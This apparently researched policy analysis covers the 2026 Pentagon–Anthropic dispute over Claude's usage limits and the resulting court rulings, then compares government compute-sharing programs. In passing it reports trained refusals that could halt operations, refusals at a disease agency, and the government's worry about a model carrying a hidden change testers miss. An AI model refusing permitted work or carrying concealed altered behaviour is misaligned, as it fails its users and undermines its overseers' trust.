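When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its affiliates, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies' output for national defense, and make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

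A designation raises the loss a developer suffers elsewhere for refusing (S in the earlier formula), while the Defense Production Act would have removed the option to refuse. Lin found the two threats inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. This criticism is a little harsh, since an army can need a product and distrust its maker. But the Pentagon chose the designation, which would deprive it of the product.

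On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to make the designation and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." But he said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two limits.

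Agencies obeyed within days. GSA took Claude off its shared AI platform. State Department officials told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access, and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders.

The formal findings came after the announcements. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed designations under two statutes on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its designation letters the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products from all systems within 180 days.

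### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael's memo rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic answered with sworn statements, which the government never rebutted, that a delivered model is static and that the company can't reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before installing it.

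During the litigation, the government dropped the claim and argued instead that a future model might contain a hidden change that testers would miss. Lin noted that the government conceded Anthropic's models were no riskier in this respect than any other developer's, since all of them are "black boxes" whose inner workings are hard to inspect. That left only the argument that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic.

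The point about delivered models weakens the Pentagon's practical argument but doesn't defeat it. Anthropic had no way to enforce its usage policy, so it could not have used the policy to stop an operation. Refusals trained into the model could still have stopped one, though the Pentagon could look for these in testing, and the Pentagon's own lawyers might have held an operation back to avoid breaking a contract.

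### Why two courts disagreed

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. It sued in California over the one made under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a 2010 law about threats to the Pentagon's most sensitive information systems. It petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, over the one made under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

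Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the 3252 designation on 26 March. In April the appeals judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered it. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The FASCSA designation therefore stayed in force for the next five months, while the 3252 designation remained blocked.

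On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She held that a company openly stating its contract terms did not fit that definition. The Pentagon conceded that Hegseth had also skipped required steps, and the record did not show what milder measures he had considered. The law did not allow him to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

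Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's own memo did much to weaken the government's case. He had written that the risk grew from "potentially manageable" to unacceptable during the talks, partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." The Pentagon had not called the limits a security risk in the two years they had been in place. Lin thought the government was quietly pursuing a deal by email while making a public example of the company, and that it would probably have signed the deal afterwards.

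The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that FASCSA refers to "any person", while the older law refers to an adversary. FASCSA covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude, and the risk that it will do so is a "certainty." He added that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but intentions are irrelevant under the law.

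The majority's ruling therefore did not depend on the claim that Anthropic could alter a delivered model. The majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also took into account the refusals at the disease agency, although Anthropic had resolved them.

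Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" and that FASCSA requires the same malicious intent as the older law, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The text partly supports both readings. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and planted code, so a reader would normally expect it to mean something similar. The majority's definition also covers nearly every software supplier, since they all decide what their products will and won't do.

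The difference in wording explains why the statutory rulings can coexist, but not why the courts disagreed over free speech, since both applied the same Constitution. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation. In its view, the Pentagon excluded a supplier that had refused a contract term, and would have been entitled to do so even if the supplier had refused quietly.

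Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit here. He asked only for a contract term, and he made the threat two days before Amodei's public refusal. Lin's argument is more convincing on the measures that reached beyond the Pentagon's own supply chain. A wish for reliable software can't explain why the National Endowment for the Arts had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor couldn't use it to answer customers' questions. She was judging those broader measures together with the designation, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only the FASCSA designation. Anthropic's refusal may have led to the designation, and its public criticism to the rest.

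The courts also differed on procedure. Lin held that the Pentagon should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard from the company first, since a short conversation would have cleared up the mistake about delivered models. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the matter was urgent, because the Iran war began within days of the break. The court also thought that hearing from Anthropic earlier would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

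On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A week later former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

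By 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, noting that it had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Requests for the full court to take a case usually fail, but a dissent and a conflicting ruling in California improve this one's chances.

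### What the threat was worth

Each of the government's measures reached a different part of Anthropic's business, and the rulings treated them differently.

| Measure | What it would cut off | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canceled Pentagon contracts | Direct sales to the Pentagon | Unaffected by the rulings, since the Pentagon may choose its suppliers |
| FASCSA designation | Use of Claude in contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force, with a rehearing request pending |
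| 3252 designation | Supply to the Pentagon's national security systems | Unlawful, per Lin |
| Hegseth's ban | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful, per Lin |
| President's order | Use by every federal agency | Unlawful, per Lin |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $10 million a year directly from the Pentagon, $150 million from contractors that use its model in Pentagon work, and $2 billion from the same contractors' other business. For simplicity, assume that all of this is profit and that the developer could not resell the chip time. If the Pentagon only cancels its own contract, S is 0, and the developer will accept a condition that costs it up to $10 million. A FASCSA designation adds $150 million, which raises the limit to $160 million. Hegseth's ban adds the remaining $2 billion, which raises the limit to $2.16 billion.

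Nearly all of the Pentagon's leverage in this example comes from the ban, the measure with the weakest legal basis. Soon after receiving the letters, Anthropic argued that the 3252 designation covered only the use of Claude "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts, regardless of what Hegseth had posted. The government largely agreed in court, where its lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for other federal work and for commercial customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The biggest part of the threat therefore lasted less than a month.

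Anthropic told the California court that if the measures stood in full, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars." This was a forecast by a company seeking a court order, so it had a strong incentive to estimate high. Some later coverage describes the billions as losses that Anthropic says it has already suffered, including Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report citing Al Jazeera and Reuters.

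If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, and Anthropic thought the threat had a one in four chance of holding up, the expected loss was at least $500 million in revenue, or five times the Pentagon agreement's yearly value at its full ceiling. Anthropic refused anyway, so either it thought the threat was weaker than that or it valued the two limits very highly. It told the court that giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." It may also have expected that refusing would attract new users, which it did.

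A threat also works only if giving in avoids the punishment. If the punishment comes either way, a developer that accepts ends up with V − c − S and one that refuses with A − S. S cancels out, so the highest c a developer will accept is V − A, the same as without a threat. Lin concluded from the government's filings that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment simply by accepting the terms on 27 February, because the Pentagon said it would still have feared a secretly altered model. If other developers believe that, such threats will be less useful to the Pentagon in future. The D.C. Circuit's account, in which the refusal caused the exclusion, makes the threat more useful.

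### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic kept both limits. It lost its direct Pentagon contracts and its place in the department's systems. Before Lin's first order, more than a hundred business customers also asked what the measures meant for them, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

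The wider collapse did not happen. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and by late October GSA was again negotiating discounts on Claude for civilian agencies. The government cited the company's growth in court as proof that it had suffered no real stigma. Lin replied that revenue after 26 March was little evidence of what the measures would have done, because her order had already blocked them. She is right, which makes the injunction the most important event in the dispute for measuring leverage. Without it, contractors would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon for at least five months.

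The designation still in force could cost Anthropic more than its legal scope suggests. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises contractors that they may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop using them if told to. These requirements may also cover a contractor's own office software, depending on the case. A company that can't easily separate its military work from the rest may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere.

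The Pentagon has added to this uncertainty. According to Steptoe, by mid-October it had not published the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, but it had suggested that contractors could not use Claude on certain systems even outside contract work. The law may not allow that. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* still tells contractors to treat the restriction as active.

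Investors were willing to buy Anthropic shares despite the designation. The company sold shares at $83 in November, and they closed the first day at $97.17. The next morning they had fallen almost to the offer price, and Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. The shares had begun to fall before he spoke, so the drop is weak evidence of how much his remarks mattered.

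He also gave a new reason, claiming that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. RedState, whose report favors the Pentagon, says that Anthropic has permitted weapons development. Michael may have been referring to older or commercial terms. Nine months of pressure had not brought the two sides' public positions any closer.

### What removing Claude cost the Pentagon

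In June and September, the Pentagon reported what share of its work it had moved off Claude, but gave no dollar figures. The 180 days allowed for removal ran out on 1 September. By 15 June, 102 days in, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows, a pace that would have finished the job in early August. But on 10 September Michael said that about a tenth of the classified work was still running on Anthropic's models. Although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, they suggest that the last systems were the hardest to move. Lin's orders don't explain the delay, since she had expressly left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

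Contractors paid for part of the switch. Their trade associations told the court about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray", and said some members had to re-engineer their products to keep their Pentagon business. The Pentagon will presumably pay for some of that later through higher prices. Its own staff had to test and approve new models, and work built around Claude had to start again with another model.

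The government also kept going back to Anthropic when it had no good substitute. In April the company announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and repairing security flaws in software. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, soon began deploying it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker. Lin took such dealings as evidence that nobody really believed Anthropic would sabotage its products. The D.C. Circuit gave them less weight and described the government's continued work with the company as limited. Either way, the dealings were a problem for the Pentagon's bargaining position, because Anthropic could see from them which of its products the government could not do without.

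The Pentagon did gain several suppliers for classified work, which it should have had earlier. It also showed that it would accept months of disruption to avoid a limit it disliked, and the next developer to refuse a term will have to take that into account.

It is less clear that the Pentagon got the unrestricted use it had fought for. OpenAI, now one of its main suppliers, still claims limits close to the two that Anthropic lost its contracts over, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But OpenAI accepted the words "all lawful purposes", which let the Pentagon say that no company was dictating terms. If that wording was the whole difference, the Pentagon replaced its main AI supplier to uphold that principle and to keep open any future uses that are lawful but that Anthropic's limits would rule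 out.

### What other developers and contractors took from it

The Pentagon's eight agreements of May 2026 are weak evidence that punishing Anthropic frightened other companies into signing. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February, before any punishment, that his other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Lin thought the measures were meant as a warning to other AI companies, but a company already willing to sign didn't need a warning.

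OpenAI's leaders did more than accept the term. According to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt, chief executive Sam Altman mentioned the strikes on Iran and the operation in Venezuela at a staff meeting in early March and told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that." In July the company published principles under which developers should help inform decisions about military AI but not make them alone.

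Four days after Anthropic went to court, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity. Groups of former judges, retired officers and civil liberties lawyers also filed in support, as did four technology trade associations. The trade associations had a direct interest because their members also sell to the government on their own terms of service.

Supporters of the Pentagon thought that Lin, not the D.C. Circuit, had departed from normal practice. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. Anthropic had offered to give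 up the business and help with the handover. The dispute is about what the government may do to a supplier that has turned it down.

Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing on the choices facing Congress, found that the government's actions had made contractors more cautious and also sent many new users to Claude. They suggested that such measures could discourage American AI companies from innovating. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the groups that had backed Anthropic, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling left contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

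Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer offers two examples of how far the D.C. Circuit's reasoning might go. A logistics company might refuse to send staff into a war zone without protection. A cloud company might warn that it will cut off a customer that doesn't pay. Without any hostile motive, both would limit something the government relies on.

AI developers are closer to the line than either of those. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI can also update the filters on its classified service, which is more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Under the majority's definition, OpenAI manipulates its product as well. The Pentagon has no reason to say so while the two are on good terms. But a contractor choosing a model to build on now has to consider how likely the model's developer is to fall out with the Pentagon. A developer that wants contractors' business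 therefore has a reason to avoid quarrels with the Pentagon, even over terms it could otherwise refuse.

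## What can a government ask for when it supplies the computing power?

The Pentagon tried to pressure a company that had billions of dollars in private sales, but governments that allocate supercomputer time mostly deal with universities and startups, which need the help more and have fewer alternatives. In April 2026 the UK gave six startups free time on its national supercomputers, and some of them agreed in return to give a government fund first refusal on later investments.

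Programs like this one have brought governments open models, published research and small claims on young companies. But no frontier developer is publicly known to have trained a leading model on a public machine. The machines are too small, and most of the programs were never meant for frontier developers.

### The main programs in late 2026

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers free time on two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Zenith, at Cambridge, replaced an older machine that had 1,024 Intel chips in October 2026, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a guide from UKRI, the country's main public research funder. The new AMD chips at Cambridge were meant to increase the center's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge*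 (2026).

AIRR measures its awards in chip hours, meaning one chip running for one hour. In the summer of 2026 a research project could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million of them. Startups can get up to a million chip hours through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that also buys shares in AI companies.

The European Union shares its supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and its member states. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) lists 19 "AI Factories" and 13 smaller "antennas", which give startups and small companies free help using the machines. EuroHPC also awards machine time as prizes, the largest of which, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, offered a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters (European Commission's *Turning strategy into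 action* (2026)). Each bid needed a lead company with experience building models of more than 100 billion parameters. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn.

India has signed up more than 38,000 chips for startups and universities under its IndiaAI Mission, according to New Kerala's *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs* (2026). The mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) and has selected twelve teams to build Indian models. Sources disagree about how much of the computing cost it covers. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed person saying the government paid the full computing cost for teams building foundation models and 40% for other work. A government paper from the Press Information Bureau puts the support at up to 25% of computing costs, through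 a mix of grants and equity.

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing center to train a language model called Apertus on Alps, one of Europe's largest machines for open science. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), acknowledges a grant of time on Alps.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers, teachers and students with computing time, data and models that federal agencies, universities and companies contribute. It began as a pilot in January 2024, and the National Science Foundation made it permanent in September 2026 by setting up an operations center. The pilot supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners (NSF). These partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia (Government Executive, 2026), so in this case a frontier developer is one of the suppliers.

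| Program | What it offers | Who it is for | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AIRR | Up to 1.4 million chip hours per project on Isambard-AI | Researchers and UK companies | Published results, and first refusal on investing in some startups |
| EU, Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | One consortium led by a company | An open model in all 24 official EU languages |
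| India, IndiaAI Mission | Subsidized use of more than 38,000 chips | Startups and universities | Indian-language models and some equity |
| Switzerland, Alps | Grants of machine time | Public research | A fully open model |
| US, NAIRR | Computing time, data and models from many sources | Researchers, teachers and students | Open, foundational research |

### From application to results

The rules are easiest to follow in the UK, where the agencies publish them in detail. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million chip hours on Isambard-AI through a competition that closed on 17 July 2026, with projects starting from 24 August.

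Applicants had to explain how their project fitted the government's priorities, such as fusion energy or medical research, and why it could not go ahead without a large machine. After UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) had checked that the bids were eligible, each applicant also had to score up to five proposals from a separate pool, so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking a competitor down. Anyone who missed the review deadline had their own bid rejected. Officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers, used a partial lottery to choose among strong ones, and made the final decision.

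Companies must also contribute their own money, because UK law limits subsidies. For a small company, the machine time can make up at most 70% of the cost of a feasibility study or industrial research project, and at most 45% if the work is closer to a finished product. Suppose a small company wants 100,000 chip hours and the government values them at £2 each, an invented price. A feasibility study would have to cost at least £286,000 in total, with the company paying £86,000. For product development, the minimum total rises to £444,000 and the company's share to £244,000.

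Winners get an offer letter and accept its terms by logging in. Quotas then spread their use over six or twelve months. University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, which apply to everyone on Isambard-AI, require users to make all results freely available and ban "any commercial use" of the machine. Users must also give the university information about their work if the government requires it. UKRI can publish details of each award, and its grant terms mention an online service, Researchfish, for reporting outcomes (University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*).

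Read literally, these terms would exclude most of the startups the government has put on the machine. One of them, Cosine, builds coding models for defense customers and is unlikely to give them away. The terms let the university agree to exceptions on which projects qualify, and startups may have separate agreements. "Commercial use" could also mean running a live product on Isambard-AI, not developing one there. In any case, the government appears to have relaxed its strictest condition for the companies it most wanted to attract.

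### How the machines compare

If all of Isambard-AI's chips ran nonstop for a year, they would supply about 48 million chip hours. Colossus, the data center that xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and could have supplied as many in ten days. It could have supplied a startup's maximum award of a million chip hours in five hours.

These comparisons treat all chips as equal, but the differences between chips are much smaller than the gaps here. Demand for the UK machines also far exceeds supply. By June 2026, more than 200 startups had asked for over 67 million chip hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 1.4 years of Isambard-AI's entire output, which the startups would have to share with every university in the country. The fund responded by doubling the startups' allocation.

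The UK government plans to expand AIRR to at least 20 times its January 2025 capacity by 2030 (*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). Even 20 machines the size of Isambard-AI would together have 109,000 chips, a little over half as many as Colossus had in early 2025.

Larger countries' governments also have less computing power than a leading AI developer. The US Department of Energy's supercomputers run on about 230 megawatts in total, according to *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a presentation on the department's AI program. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in September 2026 that xAI's Colossus 2 alone had reached about 946 megawatts, four times as much. India has 38,000 chips, a fifth as many as the original Colossus, and divides them among many users.

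Pilz and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies' share of the computing power of the AI supercomputers they could identify rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Jointly owned or partly state-funded machines made up the rest. The true shift may be larger, since companies are less likely than public owners to publish details of their machines. The rankings that governments cite have the same bias. JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine, was among the ten most powerful in the world in November 2026 (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026)), but that ranking is voluntary and leaves out many of the machines that companies have built for AI.

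Ownership of computing hardware is a better measure of a government's position as a supplier than of its access to computing. A ministry can rent chips from a private cloud, but it then has no more control over them than any other customer does.

### What governments have received

Governments that supply computing power most often ask for the model to be openly released in return. Domyn's consortium must make its model freely available and cover all 24 official EU languages, including those with few speakers and therefore little commercial appeal, such as Maltese and Irish. It had a year of machine time to use from June 2026, so nobody can judge the result yet. The open-release condition probably cost Domyn less than it would cost OpenAI, because Domyn is known mainly for serving banks and other regulated industries, and it can give away a general model and still charge for adapting it.

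Apertus is the best finished example. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), by engineers from the supercomputing center, the universities and their hardware suppliers, calls the 70-billion-parameter version a first for academia at that scale. The team had to fix slow storage and unstable connections between chips, because a machine built for many separate scientific projects is not automatically suited to one very large training run. A newer version came out in October 2026, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares its small model with open models such as Google's Gemma 3 12B, which are far from the frontier.

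India's largest award went to the startup Sarvam, which the government chose from 67 applicants, as Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs* reported. The government gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. If the chips ran throughout, they would provide 18 million chip hours, 18 times what the UK offers any one startup. The subsidy was 986.8 million rupees, about $11.6 million at 85 rupees to the dollar.

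Sarvam did not at first plan to release its models openly, but changed course after people in the industry asked why a company using taxpayers' money could keep its work closed when privately funded startups were giving theirs away (Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*). Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar answered that the government was getting equity in return for the computing power. By his account, the government had not required openness, and Sarvam agreed to it because of public criticism. By February 2026 Sarvam had released an open model that covers 22 Indian languages, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*.

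The equity may turn out to be a good deal for the state. Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam* cites a report that the government would hold 1 to 2% of the company, which investors were valuing at about $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million on paper, more than the subsidy cost, but it would give the government very little say in how Sarvam is run.

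The UK asked for less. It obtained first refusal from some startups (UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*), which normally means that when another investor makes an offer, the fund can take the deal on the same terms. This has no effect on a startup until it raises money, and perhaps little then, although some investors may not bother to negotiate a deal that the government can take from them. Recipients also undergo background checks and must obey UK law, including copyright law, which already applied to them.

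An earlier EU competition required winners' projects to "focus exclusively on civil applications" (Cineca, *Large AI Grand Challenge*). It chose four winners from 94 proposals and gave them a total of 8.8 million hours on supercomputers in Finland and Italy (TNW). Small companies accepted the civil-only condition in exchange for machine time and a share of €1 million, whereas Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts over much narrower limits on military use.

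### What the subsidy is worth to a developer

For a frontier developer, which can buy chip time elsewhere, the subsidy is tiny compared with its computing bill. Anthropic's bill in the first half of 2026 was about $2 million an hour. At an illustrative market price of $3 per chip hour, the UK's maximum startup award would be worth $3 million, which Anthropic spends in about an hour and a half. Anthropic would also have to adapt its training software to an unfamiliar machine, as the Apertus team did, and the engineers' time might cost more than the subsidy saved.

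Large companies can still use the UK's AIRR through UKRI's entry-level route, but it offers at most 10,000 chip hours, which Colossus could supply in three minutes in 2025. A company like Google might use those hours to test an AMD chip, but it would not change a policy to get them.

Soket, another Indian startup, wanted 2,000 chips to train a 120-billion-parameter model. *MeitY may seek equity in exchange for subsidised GPU access*, an article about India's technology ministry, cites industry estimates that this would cost $2.5 million to $10 million for a year, even at subsidized prices. Apart from Sarvam, none of the selected startups had raised that much. Soket was willing to give the government shares, though the article suggests that the deal could push it toward public services and away from commercial products, at least for a time. Some investors worried about conflicts between the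 state and private shareholders.

For a company like Soket, the outside option is a much smaller model or none at all, so the limit in the formula is close to the full value of the project. The limit will fall if the project succeeds. Sarvam was raising $300 million, about 26 times its computing subsidy, in a round that valued it at $1.5 billion. With that money it could rent chips for its next model from anyone, and the government's leverage would shrink to the value of any discount it could offer.

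A government supplying compute has to ask for what it wants at the start, when the startup has little money and nobody knows whether its model will be good. Equity and a right of first refusal avoid this problem by giving the state a claim that gains value as the company grows.

The government can discourage refusal in other ways. Sovereign AI runs a scheme worth up to £100 million for buying AI from startups, alongside its investments, visa support and computing awards (Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*). A startup that quarrels with the fund over one of these might fear losing the others, and that fear enters the formula as S. There is no public sign that the fund has used its support this way, but a small company may not want to take the risk.

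### What an operator can see and stop

Someone who buys access to a finished model learns about its training only what the developer chooses to disclose or the contract requires. The operator of the supercomputer it was trained on can learn more from the scheduler, the software that decides when each job runs and on which chips. The scheduler records who ran each job, how many chips it used and how long it took. Multiplying chips by hours gives the size of a training run, the figure that proposals for licensing the largest models rely on. The operator's disks also hold the training data and the copies of the model saved during training, although the operator may face legal and practical obstacles to reading them.

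The operator can enforce its rules directly. Bristol's terms let it halt any program to protect the system, other users or its own legitimate interests. It can suspend people who seem to be breaking the rules and close the accounts of those who have seriously broken them. It can share project details with UKRI or, where the law requires it, with other authorities. UKRI and the government can also pause a project to make room for "urgent national requirements".

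Bristol can even change its terms during a project by posting a new version online and giving notice of anything important, provided it acts in good faith and considers the change reasonable. Users who keep working are treated as having accepted the new terms. The Pentagon, by contrast, spent months trying to get Anthropic to change terms the two had already agreed, and the dispute went to two courts.

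A user whose job is halted has little recourse. The university limits its liability to £1,000 in most cases and keeps no backups of users' data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a startup's model will be worth £5 million when its run ends but only £500,000 if left half-trained, and that the startup can't afford to finish elsewhere. Halfway through, it would accept a new condition costing up to £4.5 million. The startup has only a half-trained model stored on someone else's disks, whereas the developer in the Pentagon's case already had a product and other customers.

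It would be hard to use that power for anything ambitious. A supplier that added new demands halfway through a run would deter future applicants, and a university would be reluctant to act as the government's enforcer. Bristol's list of allowed reasons also resembles the rules of a shared laboratory, covering security, fairness to other users, and the law.

The supplier also loses control when the user copies the finished model to another machine. A buyer's leverage starts at about that point. Open release makes the supplier's loss of control permanent, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The EU's civil-only rule could shape what its winners built, but it could not keep an army from downloading a model after its open release.

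Governments don't have even this temporary control when they pay for computing power on machines they don't run. The UK offers small companies up to £400,000 of credit with commercial cloud companies (UK government, *Cloud access call*, 2026). India announced its 40% subsidy as coupons. In these cases the cloud company holds the records and can stop the job, so the government would have to get the company's cooperation by contract or by law.

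Europe is about to do this on a much larger scale. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI Gigafactories" with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. EuroHPC and 18 member states will together buy time on machines that the winning consortia run (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, 2026). The bidding deadlines have since moved to 3 December for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones (Playtech, *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei*, 2026), so the first sites are very unlikely to open before 2028. The full €30 billion would cover about two years of Anthropic's computing bill at its early 2026 rate, but it will be spread across up to seven sites and several years. The contracts for machine time could still require operators to keep records or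 to stop a job at the government's request, and the EU will have to pay to add these terms later if the first contracts leave them out.

All of these governments also depend on a few American chip companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. Bristol's terms for Isambard-AI, a British public machine, require users to obey US export controls, so the US government has in effect placed a condition on it without paying for any of it.

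### The Genesis Mission

The United States has the largest public AI-for-science program, the Genesis Mission, and American companies both contribute to it and benefit from it. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with commercial AI. The department signed agreements with 24 organizations (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*), including, according to FedScoop, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.

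In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) said that its Genesis partners had committed more than $800 million, including cloud credits, access to their models, expertise and some direct funding. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements had a combined ceiling of $800 million, of which the Pentagon had committed about 1%. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because many Genesis partners are not AI developers, and companies may value their own credits at list price, which is well above what the credits cost them. Still, under Genesis the companies are contributing to the government's project, whereas under the Pentagon agreements the government pays them.

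The department can offer data, expertise and a shared platform that developers can't easily buy. Its laboratories hold decades of data from experiments on fusion, materials and nuclear physics, and they employ scientists who can tell whether a model's answer is right. In its first funding round, the department opened the American Science Cloud, a shared platform for models, data and supercomputers, to 342 organizations, including private companies (GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI-enabled research*). An AI developer that wants to show its model can do science would value a place on the platform, as OpenAI seems to have valued one at Los Alamos.

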